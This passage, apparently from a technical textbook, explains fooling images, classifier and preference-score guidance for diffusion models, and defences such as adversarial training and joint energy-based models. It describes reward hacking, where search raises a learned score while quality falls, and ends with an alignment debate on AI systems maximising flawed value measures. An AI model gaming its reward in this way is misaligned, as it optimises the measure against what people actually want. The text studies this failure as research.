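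Later models work the same way. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), classifier-free guidance lowered the FID of DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based diffusion model, from 9.62 to 2.27.

### What the network predicts

Training-free guidance depends on x̂_0, which different diffusion models compute in different ways. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compares networks that predict the noise ε, the clean image x, or the velocity v = x − ε, which points from the noise to the image. The paper defines the noisy image as z_t = t x + (1 − t) ε, so t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the clean image.

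A noise predictor recovers the clean image as x̂ = (z_t − (1 − t) ε_θ)/t. Substituting the definition of z_t gives

x̂ − x = ((1 − t)/t) (ε − ε_θ)

so recovery multiplies any error in the predicted noise by (1 − t)/t. The factor is 1 halfway through the run, 19 at t = 0.05 and 99 at t = 0.01. For a velocity predictor the factor is 1 − t, which never exceeds 1, and a network that outputs the clean image needs no conversion.

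Which network is better also depends on the size of the errors these factors multiply. For a given z_t, a mistake in the clean image corresponds to a mistake t/(1 − t) times as large in the noise, which exactly cancels the amplification. A perfect noise predictor would give the same x̂ as a perfect clean-image predictor, but at t = 0.01 an imperfect one has to be 99 times as accurate to give an equally good x̂. Lee and Lee cite evidence from earlier work that real networks fall short of this at heavy noise. They prove that if the error stays above some fixed level, its accumulated effect on a guided run has no upper limit as the starting point approaches pure noise. The proof also assumes that the classifier has smooth gradients, an assumption Shen and colleagues give reasons to doubt.

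The number of dimensions makes things worse, because a noise predictor has to get the noise right in every one of them.

Lee and Lee tested this on data simple enough to check exactly. The points lie along two crossed lines in a plane, one line per class, with slight scatter. A fixed projection places the plane in a space of up to 512 dimensions. For each number of dimensions, they trained three networks that differed only in what they predicted, then used a separate classifier to guide 10,000 samples towards one line. A sample counts as on the manifold if its distance from the line is within the threshold that 95 per cent of the real points meet. The table gives the percentage of samples on the manifold.

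| Network predicts | 2 dimensions | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 72.4 | 93.3 |
| Velocity | 96.2 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |
| Noise | 65.8 | 76.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 0.5 |

At 128 dimensions, the classifier accepted 99.5 per cent of the velocity predictor's samples, but only 43.7 per cent of the samples were near the line. At least 55 per cent were therefore fooling examples, which the classifier accepted even though they were unlike the data.

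The ranking is the same at every size, and it stayed the same at 512 dimensions when Lee and Lee replaced the lines with two arcs. The exact figures are less reliable, because each comes from one random seed and the dip to 72.4 per cent for clean-data prediction has no obvious explanation. The test measures distance only after projecting each sample back to the plane, so it does not detect any drift in the other 510 dimensions. The networks also had only 256 units per layer, probably too few to represent 512 independent noise values. A wider network might have predicted noise better.

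The comparison is less controlled with real images, where Lee and Lee used published ImageNet models. DiT predicts noise and SiT predicts velocity, both in a compressed version of the image. PixelFlow predicts velocity and JiT predicts the clean image, both in pixels. DiT and SiT make the fairest pair because they share an architecture and training data, while JiT differs from them in several ways. Training one pixel model in all three ways would be fairer, but Li and He had found that the noise-predicting version hardly works in pixel space, with an FID of 372 compared with 8.6 for clean-image prediction.

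JiT produced the most realistic guided images on Lee and Lee's benchmark of bird species, but results were more mixed in their style-transfer test. In that test, guidance pushed pictures of ImageNet objects towards the textures of a painting style, and a separate classifier checked whether the object was still identifiable. At DiT's strongest setting, the object was identifiable in only 1.5 per cent of its pictures, while JiT's largest tested version matched the style about as closely and kept the object identifiable in 49.5 per cent. At a somewhat weaker style match, the figures were 71 per cent for SiT and 64 per cent for JiT, and SiT also matched the style slightly better. The evidence against predicting noise is therefore fairly strong, but the case for predicting clean images rather than velocity is less settled.

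### Choosing a method and its settings

| Way to supply the class | What needs training | Extra work per step | Possible targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for noisy images | The classifier | One gradient through the classifier | The classifier's labels |
| Training-free guidance | Nothing | One gradient through the classifier and the diffusion model | Anything a clean-image scorer can judge |
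| Classifier-free guidance | A diffusion model that accepts labels | A second run of the diffusion model | Labels or captions the model learned |

Classifier-free guidance is the safest choice for an ordinary class that the diffusion model can already generate. If a particular classifier must also label the image correctly, one can generate several images and keep those that pass. This doesn't use the classifier's gradient, so the generation process can't exploit the classifier. Training-free guidance is worth its risks when no diffusion model can generate the class, or when the aim is to see what a particular classifier responds to.

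The guidance strength needs tuning for each model. The confidence of the classifier that supplies the gradient is not a reliable measure for this, because it rises whether or not the picture improves. It is better to start low and increase the strength until the class is clear, stopping if colours saturate or the pictures start to look alike. Published scales also follow different conventions. An unguided model has a scale of 1 in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* but w = 0 in Ho and Salimans, so the scale of 1.5 that worked best for DiT is w = 0.5 in Ho and Salimans's convention.

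With a clean-image classifier, augmentations cost so little time that there is hardly any reason to leave them out.

The prediction target is fixed when a diffusion model is trained, so in practice it matters when choosing between published models. If only a noise predictor is available, one can make the guidance weight proportional to √α_t, as FreeDoM mostly does and as the analysis by Shen and colleagues supports. This offsets the division by √α_t in the formula for x̂_0. At α_t = 0.01, it cuts the guidance to a tenth of its full strength, which also reduces the classifier's influence on the layout.

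## Training the classifier to resist fooling

The methods so far leave the classifier unchanged and add a model of natural images to the search. Someone who can retrain the classifier could instead change how it responds to unnatural images. The simplest way is to include some fooling images in its training data.

### An extra class for fooling images

An ordinary softmax classifier can't reject a picture as belonging to none of its classes, so Nguyen and colleagues tried adding a class for fooling images. They evolved CPPN images to fool a network, added a sample of them to the training set under the new label, and trained a second network on the enlarged set. Then they evolved new images to fool the second network.

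They continued on MNIST until they had 15 networks. They added 6,000 fooling images in the first round and 1,000 in each later one, so the extra class eventually made up about a quarter of the training set. Evolution kept finding new fooling images. Median confidence in these images fell to 72.5 per cent for the fourth network and 76.1 per cent for the seventh, but rose back to 99.15 per cent for the fifteenth.

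On ImageNet, one round of retraining with an added class of fooling images lowered the classifier's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6 per cent. The added class contained 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class, and retraining did not prevent fooling without this imbalance.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. To see what the second network had learned, they gave it 70 recognisable CPPN pictures from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although it had not been trained on any like them. The network had therefore learned to detect the CPPN style, which made it harder to fool with CPPNs but also led it to reject recognisable pictures.

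Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 on three classifiers, using 10,000 fooling images to retrain only the final layer. The table gives the median confidence that each search reached before and after retraining. SPOOF, the search that changes single pixels on a black canvas, had 50,000 queries per class before retraining and 150,000 after. The other searches had the same budget both times.

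| Search | AlexNet before (%) | AlexNet after (%) | ResNet-50 before (%) | ResNet-50 after (%) | ViT-B/16 before (%) | ViT-B/16 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN evolution | 90.81 | 83.97 | 51.62 | 60.05 | 79.48 | 75.42 |
| Direct coding | 99.91 | 99.72 | 79.51 | 2.60 | 99.49 | 99.95 |
| SPOOF | 96.85 | 97.24 | 98.02 | 99.72 | 99.61 | 99.99 |

Retraining clearly succeeded only against direct coding on ResNet-50, and the search still fooled that classifier for 35.4 per cent of the classes. Retraining also slowed SPOOF down, but with the larger budget SPOOF reached higher confidence than before on all three classifiers.

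### Why the protection is narrow

These figures do not directly show that a classifier trained to resist one search can still be fooled by another, because Gupta and colleagues apparently retrained each classifier separately for each search, using that search's images. If so, the ResNet-50 that resisted direct coding was a different copy from the one that SPOOF fooled. There are still good reasons to expect that resistance to one search would not carry over.

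To use the extra class, the network only has to learn what separates that class's training images from photographs. Direct coding fills the whole canvas with static, whereas SPOOF leaves about 98 per cent of it black, so a network trained to detect dense static would not necessarily respond to scattered dots. The Picbreeder result also suggests this, since that network had learned to recognise a style rather than unrecognisable images in general.

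The extra class is also not an independent check, because its logit enters the softmax that gives the confidence in "lion". A search for higher confidence in "lion" therefore favours changes that lower the fooling logit. SPOOF, for example, keeps a dot if it makes the image look less like the known fooling images, even if the "lion" logit hasn't changed.

Adjusting only the final layer may have weakened the protection further. The new logit is a weighted sum of features that the network learned from photographs, and these may not include anything that reliably marks a fooling image. On AlexNet, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the whole network and cut the CPPN median from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent, while Gupta and colleagues cut it only from 90.8 to 84.0 per cent with a similar number of fooling images. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that retraining the whole network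 is worth the computation.

### Low confidence around noise

A collection of fooling images will always lag behind new search methods. Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become extremely confident far from the data, train on noise instead, which a program can produce without limit. Half of their noise images are random pixels and half are training photographs with the pixels shuffled. They blur both kinds and stretch the contrast. The training loss is

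average of −log p(y|x) over photographs + λ · average of max_c log p(c|z) over noise images z

where λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is lowest when the classifier spreads its confidence evenly, which means 10 per cent each for ten classes.

On CIFAR-10, training the classifier to be unsure about noise images lowered its average confidence on them from 82.5 to 10.0 per cent. But when Hein and colleagues repeated their search around each noise image for images that raised the classifier's confidence, the average rose to 98.5 per cent. Their stronger method therefore runs such a search during training. It takes 40 gradient steps from each noise image towards higher confidence, then trains the classifier to be unsure about the resulting image. After this training, a search of 200 steps reached an average confidence of only 11.2 per cent.

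The stronger method had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The error rate fell from 8.87 to 8.44 per cent on CIFAR-10 and rose from 0.51 to 0.66 per cent on MNIST.

However, the final test used the same kind of noise as the training and stayed within the same distance of it. Someone making a fooling image can start from any image and change it by any amount, and a black canvas with a few dots is very unlike blurred noise. In Hein and colleagues' test with scaled-up noise, the share of projected images that received more than 95 per cent confidence fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2 per cent for SVHN. The training also left the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100 unchanged at 76.4 per cent.

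Rashid and colleagues add a guarantee far from the data by changing the formula for the extra class. An ordinary logit is a weighted sum of the features G(x) in the network's last hidden layer. Their extra logit uses the squares of those features:

z_extra = w · G(x)² + b, with every weight in w positive

Suppose there is a single feature g, with a "lion" logit of 5g and an extra-class logit of 0.1g² − 10. At g = 10 the logits are 50 and 0, so the classifier chooses "lion". At g = 100 they are 500 and 990, and the extra class gets nearly all the probability. The quadratic logit eventually exceeds any linear one as g grows, and the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to distance once the input is far enough away. Rashid and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the extra class eventually has the highest logit in almost every direction.

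They trained the extra class on 300,000 assorted images from outside the data set. Then they set a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar inputs it accepted. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier accepted all of the random noise multiplied by 10,000, while the one with the extra class accepted none of it.

Valid images can't be that far away, though. The new CIFAR-10 classifier accepted 6.0 per cent of the unfamiliar inputs with valid pixel values, compared with 51.1 per cent for the ordinary one. A classifier whose extra class had a plain linear logit accepted 5.7 per cent, so for valid images the benefit seems to come from the outside training images rather than from the squares. Rashid and colleagues did not run a search against their classifier, and they leave training on adversarial examples to future work.

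### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was designed to stop adversarial examples, but it also changes the classifier's gradients in a way that helps with generating images. Ordinary training minimises the loss on each photograph. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that a small change δ can cause:

min over weights of: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of −log p(y | x + δ) ]

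Here Δ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those with length below some limit. Each training step takes a few gradient steps to find a harmful δ, then adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels x + δ correctly.

A simplified example shows why the gradients come to resemble the class. Suppose photographs of tigers and lions differ in two ways. A faint texture raises every colour value by 0.005 in tigers and lowers it by 0.005 in lions, and stripes change one value in a hundred by 0.2. An ordinary classifier can get plenty of evidence from the texture, because small contributions from 150,528 values add up. But if δ can change each value by up to 0.01, it can turn the texture's +0.005 into −0.005, so a classifier that relies on texture gets the answer wrong. It can only weaken the stripes from 0.2 to 0.19. Training against δ therefore shifts the classifier's weights from the texture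 to the stripes, and following the image gradient towards "tiger" then draws stripes.

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras et al., 2019) describes this training as building a prior into the classifier. But the prior covers only the features the classifier uses, so the rest of the picture can still be implausible.

Such gradients produced the most vivid bird images in tests by Shen's group, but often led to unrecognisable pictures in the searches for disagreement that Reznik's group described.

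### Images from a single robust classifier

Santurkar and colleagues generate images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and no separate image model. They fit a Gaussian to the photographs of a class, using the mean and covariance of the pixel values, and draw a random starting image from it. Then they use gradient descent to lower the classifier's loss for that class, keeping the image within a set distance of the starting image. The starting image carries some information about the colours and layout of real photographs, so the method still relies partly on a prior from outside the classifier.

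For ImageNet, the generated pictures had an Inception score of 259.0, above the 233.1 for BigGAN, the leading generator at the time. Real ImageNet photographs scored 331.9. But the generated pictures had a much worse FID than BigGAN's, 36.0 compared with 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often transfer between networks, so the Inception network is also very confident about them. High confidence doesn't improve FID in this way. The high Inception score is therefore poor evidence of realism, even though the published samples plainly show features of their classes.

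The robust classifier was 45 per cent accurate on ImageNet, compared with about 76 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Images generated with the robust classifier can still have convincing features, because a classifier may have learned what a spaniel's coat looks like and still misclassify one breed of spaniel as another.

Even a robust classifier's gradients highlight the wrong features if the classifier relies on them. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to separate horses from zebras and used them to turn one animal into the other. With one kind of limit on δ, the classifier relied on the background, so the search did not meaningfully change the animal. They recommend training on richer data, where the background is less likely to reveal the class.

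### Robust guidance for diffusion models

A robust classifier can also supply the class gradient while a diffusion model supplies the prior. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, trained one for this purpose. Each training example goes through these steps:

```
x   ← training photograph with label y
t   ← random noise level
x_t ← x with noise of level t
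repeat up to 7 times, stopping once the label is wrong:
    change x_t along the gradient that raises the loss
    keep the total change within length 0.5
train the classifier to give label y to the result
```

Stopping early matters because a heavily noisy image is already hard to classify. Early in training, the classifier makes many mistakes, so it mostly sees images without an added attack. The attacks become stronger as the classifier improves.

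Kawar and colleagues argue that this training constrains the classifier's gradients. A classifier trained with the ordinary loss can have accurate outputs but useless gradients, as in the example with ripples. The adversarial loss depends on the gradient because the attack follows it.

They compared the new classifier with the one that Dhariwal and Nichol had trained on noisy images without attacks. Both guided the same diffusion model, which already received the class label, to make 50,000 ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels.

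| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The improvement in FID is small. Precision rose and recall fell, but increasing the guidance scale has the same effect, so part of the difference may come from stronger guidance rather than better guidance. The robust classifier did best at a scale of 1, the value Bayes' rule gives, while the ordinary classifier did best at 0.5.

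The opinion survey is better evidence, because quirks of the Inception network can't affect people's judgements. Raters saw 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same class and random seed, and were asked to choose the picture that looked more realistic and closer to its label. In 61.5 per cent of the pairs, most raters who chose a side preferred the robust classifier's picture, and in 31.5 per cent most preferred the ordinary classifier's. This preference is clear but modest. Kawar and colleagues did not count how often either classifier accepted a picture of the wrong thing, so the effect on fooling is unknown.

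### Reading p(x) from the classifier's logits

A joint energy-based model (JEM), which Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses one network as both classifier and prior. It interprets the logits as giving the joint probability of an image and a label:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all images and labels add up to 1. Summing over the labels gives

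p(x) = Σ_j exp(z_j) / Z

and dividing the first formula by the second gives back the usual softmax for p(y|x).

The construction is possible because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. In the earlier example, the logits were 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "fox". Subtracting 10 from each leaves the confidence in "dog" at 93.6 per cent, but the JEM then rates the image as e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less plausible. Training an ordinary classifier doesn't constrain this shift, so the sum of its exponentials is a poor measure of plausibility.

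In a JEM, the score of p(x) is Σ_j p_j ∂z_j/∂x, which is the term that the softmax gradient subtracts. Adding the prior gradient to the class gradient therefore leaves only the gradient of the class logit, ∂z_c/∂x. If the classifier is a good JEM, maximising the logit, as Simonyan's group did in 2013, is the correct search with an equally weighted prior.

Training is the difficult part because Z depends on every possible image, so nobody can calculate it. Instead, each training step uses Langevin dynamics to draw images with high p(x) under the current network. It then raises log Σ_j exp(z_j) on real photographs and lowers it on the drawn images. In effect, training finds unnatural images with high p(x) and lowers their p(x) at every step, whereas an extra fooling class does this once per round.

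If the short sampling runs miss regions where the network is wrong, training doesn't correct the network there and can collapse. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) write that such training still takes a lot of computation and careful stabilisation. For ImageNet, they trained only in the compressed space of an existing autoencoder.

### Combining joint models with adversarial training

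Adversarial training seems to help with the instability. Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, report that training a JEM on adversarial examples made it more stable and improved its CIFAR-10 pictures. FID was 85.12 for a robust classifier alone, 48.25 for a JEM called JEM++ and 41.17 for the combination. When they started each search by following the class gradient and then ran Langevin dynamics, the Inception score rose from 8.71 to 9.28, but FID worsened to 47.92. Santurkar and colleagues' results had the same split between the two scores. The combined model also produced less varied images than ordinary JEMs.

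*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops the combination further, using a training objective with three terms. One trains the classifier to label attacked images correctly, another raises p(x) on photographs, and the third makes attacked images about as plausible under the model as the photographs they came from.

With the labelling term alone, FID was 173.5 and training collapsed at epoch 41 of 100. Adding the term for attacked images prevented the collapse and lowered FID to 42.6. Adding the term for photographs lowered it only slightly further, to 39.7.

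The best version reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 96.1 per cent for standard training. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, it classified 66.3 per cent of the images correctly. The networks in the comparison that had only adversarial training scored between 82 and 88 per cent on ordinary images and at most 55.5 per cent under attack. The best version's FID of 27.4 was better than the original JEM's 38.4, but the best earlier joint model had reached 17.4 with much less robustness. On ImageNet, Jiang and colleagues trained on only 100 classes, at 64 × 64 pixels.

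Chang Ortega and colleagues tested whether learning p(x) makes a classifier agree more with people. They trained JEMs with the same architecture and data but varied a mixing weight α, where 0 means learning only p(y|x) and 1 means learning only p(x). On all six comparisons with human judgement, the best α was between these extremes, ranging from about 0.3 for which parts of a picture matter to about 0.8 for how unsure people are about a label.

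One of these comparisons used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It is relevant here because fooling images often have the texture of a class without its shape. People classify the combined pictures by shape about 96 per cent of the time. The best mixed models did so nearly 70 per cent of the time, well above ResNet-50. Running Langevin dynamics on the pictures shifted the models' decisions further towards shape when α was at least 0.3, but had almost no effect when α was 0. A model that relies more on shape should be harder to fool with texture alone, but Chang Ortega and colleagues did not test this on fooling images.

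### Accuracy or computation

| Change | Ordinary accuracy before (%) | Ordinary accuracy after (%) | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, AlexNet on ImageNet | 57.4 | 57.4 | Making fooling images and retraining |
| Low confidence around noise, CIFAR-10 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 40 gradient steps per noise image in training |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 82–88 | Several gradient steps per training image |
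| JEM with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 96.1 | 90.4 | Sampling and attacks at every training step |
| Separate diffusion prior | Unchanged | Unchanged | Many runs of a large network per generated image |

The two changes that preserve accuracy make the classifier less confident about particular kinds of unnatural image, but there is little evidence that following its gradient then produces recognisable images. Adversarial training and JEMs do improve the gradient, but they make the classifier less accurate on ordinary photographs. Using a separate prior avoids this loss of accuracy. Kawar and colleagues used 250 diffusion steps for each picture, which is slow compared with classifying a photograph, but anyone can download a pretrained diffusion model instead of training one.

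The loss of accuracy need not matter for generating pictures, because one can train a robust copy of the classifier, use it only to guide a diffusion model, and keep the original to label photographs and check the results. Retraining does not help someone who wants to know what an existing classifier responds to, because the pictures would show what the new classifier responds to instead.

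## Replacing the class label with a learned preference score

Someone using a text-to-image diffusion model wants a picture that fits a written prompt and looks good, which a list of classes can't express. Several groups have therefore trained networks to predict which pictures people like. HPSv2 and PickScore learned from human preferences between images, and they score a picture together with its prompt. Aesthetic Score rates attractiveness from the picture alone. Each network returns a single number, so a search can follow its gradient as it would a classifier's.

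The search can also fail in the same way with a preference score. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the quality it was supposed to measure gets worse. The resulting images are not always fooling images in the strict sense, because people can often recognise something in them, but it may not be what the prompt asked for.

### Searching over the starting noise

For a given prompt, a diffusion model turns noise into a picture by a fixed series of steps, so the noise can serve as a latent code. Noise optimisation looks for noise that leads to a highly rated picture and leaves the model's weights alone. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, run it as follows:

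```
z ← Gaussian noise
repeat 50 times:
    x ← image that the diffusion model draws from z    (100 denoising steps)
    r ← preference score of x
    g ← gradient of r with respect to z                (back through every step)
    z ← z + α · g
return the image drawn from z
```

Their sampler also adds fresh noise at each denoising step, and in the experiments the search changes all of that noise too.

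They tested an earlier method of this kind, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), with the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and Aesthetic Score as the target. The result scored highly but did not show a fly, even though the diffusion model was still receiving the prompt with classifier-free guidance on. Aesthetic Score doesn't depend on the prompt, so the search was not penalized for dropping the fly.

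Cruder targets make the failure easier to see. When the target was darkness, DNO produced almost completely black pictures and left out the white cat in the prompt. When the target was a small JPEG file, the picture faded until it was nearly blank.

### Why small changes to the noise are no safeguard

DNO already penalises noise that would be improbable as a random draw. Zhai and colleagues argue that no restriction on the noise is enough, because two nearly identical noise samples can lead to very different images. They support this with a chain in which an "image" is a single number:

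x_(t−1) = θ x_t + ε_t

The chain starts from the noise z and runs for T steps, and each ε_t is fresh noise with variance σ². For two starting points z_1 and z_2, the final distributions differ by

KL = θ^(2T) (θ² − 1) (z_1 − z_2)² / (2σ² (θ^(2T) − 1))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. With T = 10 and σ = 1, two starting points 0.1 apart give a KL of 0.015 if θ is 2, which is negligible, and about 50 if θ is 100. The distance between the starting points therefore means little unless one knows how strongly the network amplifies differences.

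This example rules out a bound that holds for every network, but not a bound for a particular one, because for any fixed θ the KL still shrinks to zero as the starting points approach each other. A sampler that adds no noise between steps is a better example, since with θ = 2, ten steps turn a difference of 0.1 into one of 102.4.

Zhai and colleagues also show cases where a tiny change to the noise gave a very different picture for the same prompt. The new picture is not necessarily bad, since any new noise sample also gives a different picture. But if small changes can produce many different pictures, a search limited to small changes can still find some that the scoring network overrates.

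### MIRA's penalty on the images

MIRA moves the penalty from the noise to the images. Its loss is

−r(x) + β KL[ images from z ‖ images from z_0 ]

where z_0 is the original noise and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL is impossible to compute for real images, so Zhai and colleagues replace it with an estimate from the diffusion model's own score s (the gradient of log density, not the preference score):

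S_0 − S, where S = Σ_t σ_t² ‖s(x_t)‖²

S comes from the current run and S_0 from the run with the original noise. If σ_t is the noise level at step t, each term is the squared length of the noise the model predicts. The penalty therefore grows when the model predicts less noise in total than it did with the original noise.

The estimate is loose. S_0 − S can be negative, which a true KL never is, so the search is rewarded for any change that makes the model predict more noise. Once the search controls the noise at every step, each run can produce only one image, and the KL between distributions that each contain a single, different image is infinite. The formula is better treated as a heuristic that has to be justified by the experiments.

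The table gives results for 45 animal prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with separate runs for Aesthetic Score and for brightness. "Preferred" is the share of prompts for which the language model GPT-4o chose the method's picture over an unoptimised one. "Best of 50" means generating 50 pictures and keeping the one with the highest score.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | Preferred (%) | Brightness | Preferred (%) | Minutes per image |
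|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 5.367 | – | −0.123 | – | 0.04 |
| Best of 50 | 6.111 | 55.6 | 0.105 | 75.6 | 1.64 |
| DNO | 9.044 | 42.2 | 0.945 | 75.6 | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.646 | 60.0 | 0.805 | 91.1 | 5 |

DNO raised Aesthetic Score by far the most, but GPT-4o liked its pictures less than the unoptimised ones. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's pictures most often, but MIRA raised Aesthetic Score by only 0.28. Best of 50 raised it by 0.74 in a third of the time, and its preference rate was lower by only two prompts out of 45. The case for using MIRA to make pictures more attractive, instead of picking the best of many samples, is therefore weak. The case is stronger for brightness, because very bright pictures are rare among ordinary samples. Best of 50 found hardly any, while MIRA got most of the way to DNO's brightness and still produced pictures that GPT-4o preferred.

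Zhai and colleagues also compared the pictures with 900 unoptimised ones using CMMD, a measure of distance between sets of images. The distance was 0.281 for DNO and 0.063 for MIRA. CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was 22.96 for DNO and 25.96 for MIRA.

GPT-4o was told to avoid oversaturated, oversharpened and completely black or white pictures, which are typical faults of DNO, so its verdicts are probably biased towards MIRA. In the human study, a hundred volunteers were given no such list and chose the picture they would rather receive for the prompt. MIRA won 80.3 per cent of the comparisons with DNO, but only 55.75 per cent on SDXL, a larger diffusion model, with HPSv2 as the target.

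The penalty also needs tuning. Zhai and colleagues used a β of 0.2 for Aesthetic Score, 0.5 for HPSv2 and PickScore, and 1 for brightness. Reward hacking returned when β was low, and the target hardly improved when it was high. The preference score can't show which has happened, so choosing β requires another measure, such as CLIPScore.

### High-frequency artefacts

*Spectral Evolution Search* (SES; Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead searches only the low frequencies of the starting noise. Ye, Duan and colleagues argue that gradient methods such as DNO often raise the score through high-frequency artefacts that people can't see at first but that eventually spoil the picture's texture.

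They chose low frequencies because these have the most influence on the picture. When they added changes of equal size to SDXL's starting noise in eight frequency bands, averaging over 100 prompts, the effect on the result fell steadily as frequency rose. Their explanation treats the denoiser as a filter that keeps the fraction

SNR / (SNR + 1)

of each frequency, where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. Gaussian noise has the same power at all frequencies, while the power of photographs falls with the square of frequency. If the ratio is 1 at some frequency, it is therefore 0.01 at ten times that frequency. The filter then keeps half of a change at the lower frequency and 1 per cent of a change at the higher one. Applied over the whole run, this lets coarse changes survive and removes most fine ones.

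SES splits the noise with a wavelet transform, which separates coarse structure from fine detail, and freezes the detail. Each level of splitting cuts the number of values to search by a factor of four. The search itself uses no gradient:

```
start with a standard Gaussian over the coarse values
repeat until the budget runs out:
    draw several sets of coarse values
    add the frozen detail, generate each image and score it
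    move the Gaussian's mean and variance towards the best sets found so far
draw the final coarse values from the Gaussian
```

This should block faint patterns that the search adds to the fine detail of the noise. It offers much less protection against the failures described above, because a black picture is about as low in frequency as a picture can be, and a missing fly changes the content rather than the texture. SES also differs from DNO in using no gradient, so a comparison between the two can't show how much of any improvement comes from the choice of frequencies. Leaving out the gradient doesn't prevent fooling by itself, since evolution and SPOOF both fooled classifiers without one.

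In MIRA's examples, tiny changes to the noise altered the whole picture. This can be consistent with the finding that fine, high-frequency changes matter little, because an ordinary small change to the noise also includes low frequencies.

### Penalties that delay the failure

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to adjust a diffusion model's weights, rewarding the model for images that score well. A second network, the critic, is trained to predict the final score from a half-finished, noisy image. The critic's gradient can also steer sampling, as in classifier guidance, but with the predicted score in place of a class.

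The kind of reward hacking depended on the target. When the target was a score that predicts human preference, the pictures converged on a few styles, colours and templates. The results were worse with GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement. The pictures contained the objects, but their backgrounds became simple or vanished.

A common remedy is a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Liang and colleagues found that the penalty mainly slowed the runs down. When runs with and without it reached similar scores, their pictures had similar faults. The researchers report this as an observation, without measurements, so it is uncertain how generally it holds.

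A standard result helps to explain it. If p_0 is the original model's distribution of images and training maximises the average score r minus β times the KL from p_0, the best possible distribution is

q(x) ∝ p_0(x) exp( r(x) / β )

This has the same form as the earlier product of a prior and a classifier, with r/β in place of the weighted log confidence. But a preference score isn't necessarily capped at zero, as a log confidence is. With β = 0.2, each extra point of score multiplies an image's probability, relative to the original model, by e⁵, or about 148. DNO's gain of 3.68 points in Aesthetic Score would multiply it by nearly 100 million. If the scoring network makes an error that large on some unnatural picture, the prior must assign that picture a very low probability to outweigh the error.

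The formula also shows that a large enough β can prevent serious faults, not just delay them, because training settles before the score gets high enough for them to appear. But stopping an unpenalised run early might work as well. A useful test would compare pictures with equal scores, as Liang and colleagues did. For MIRA, that would mean stopping DNO when it reached MIRA's score of 5.646. Zhai and colleagues don't report this comparison, so some of MIRA's advantage may come from optimising less.

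Liang and colleagues had more success training on several targets at once. Adding HPS, a human-preference score, to GenEval restored richer scenes but slowed progress on each target. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the GenEval score reached 0.976 when it was the only target and 0.924 when training also included HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Liang and colleagues recommend stopping early because the shortcuts still returned when training ran long enough.

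### The argument over maximally face-like images

The same failure comes up in a dispute about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. One argument for expecting disaster is that human values are fragile, so an AI that learns them with one component missing could bring about a worthless future. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, answered that one could say the same of faces, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal. Yet systems that learn to generate faces do include noses, so machines may learn values equally well.

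Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted that an AI can learn what a face is, but replied that the real test is the image it would rate as most face-like, and that this image does not look human. Soares also raised other objections, including that an AI's knowing a human concept doesn't mean anyone can make the AI aim at it.

One commenter thought the test was confused. For a face generator, the natural choice for the most face-like image is the one at the most probable latent code, and setting the code to zero gives a normal face. Searching for the input that maximises a classifier's face output would give something stranger, but people don't generate faces that way.

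A defender of Soares replied that maximising is still the relevant case. Someone who wants an excellent essay wants the one that scores highest for quality, not the most probable one. Similarly, an AI choosing between possible futures would need a measure of how good each one is, and that measure would have to stay reliable while the AI searched for high scores. Building such a measure is much harder than modelling typical examples.

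An opponent answered that good image generators sample from a conditional distribution, such as images given the word "face", and do not maximise anything. Optimising an image against a classifier alone was an older technique that worked badly. A planning system could follow the newer pattern by combining a model of realistic futures with a learned score for how good each future is. Developers could also keep retraining the scoring model as the planner improved.

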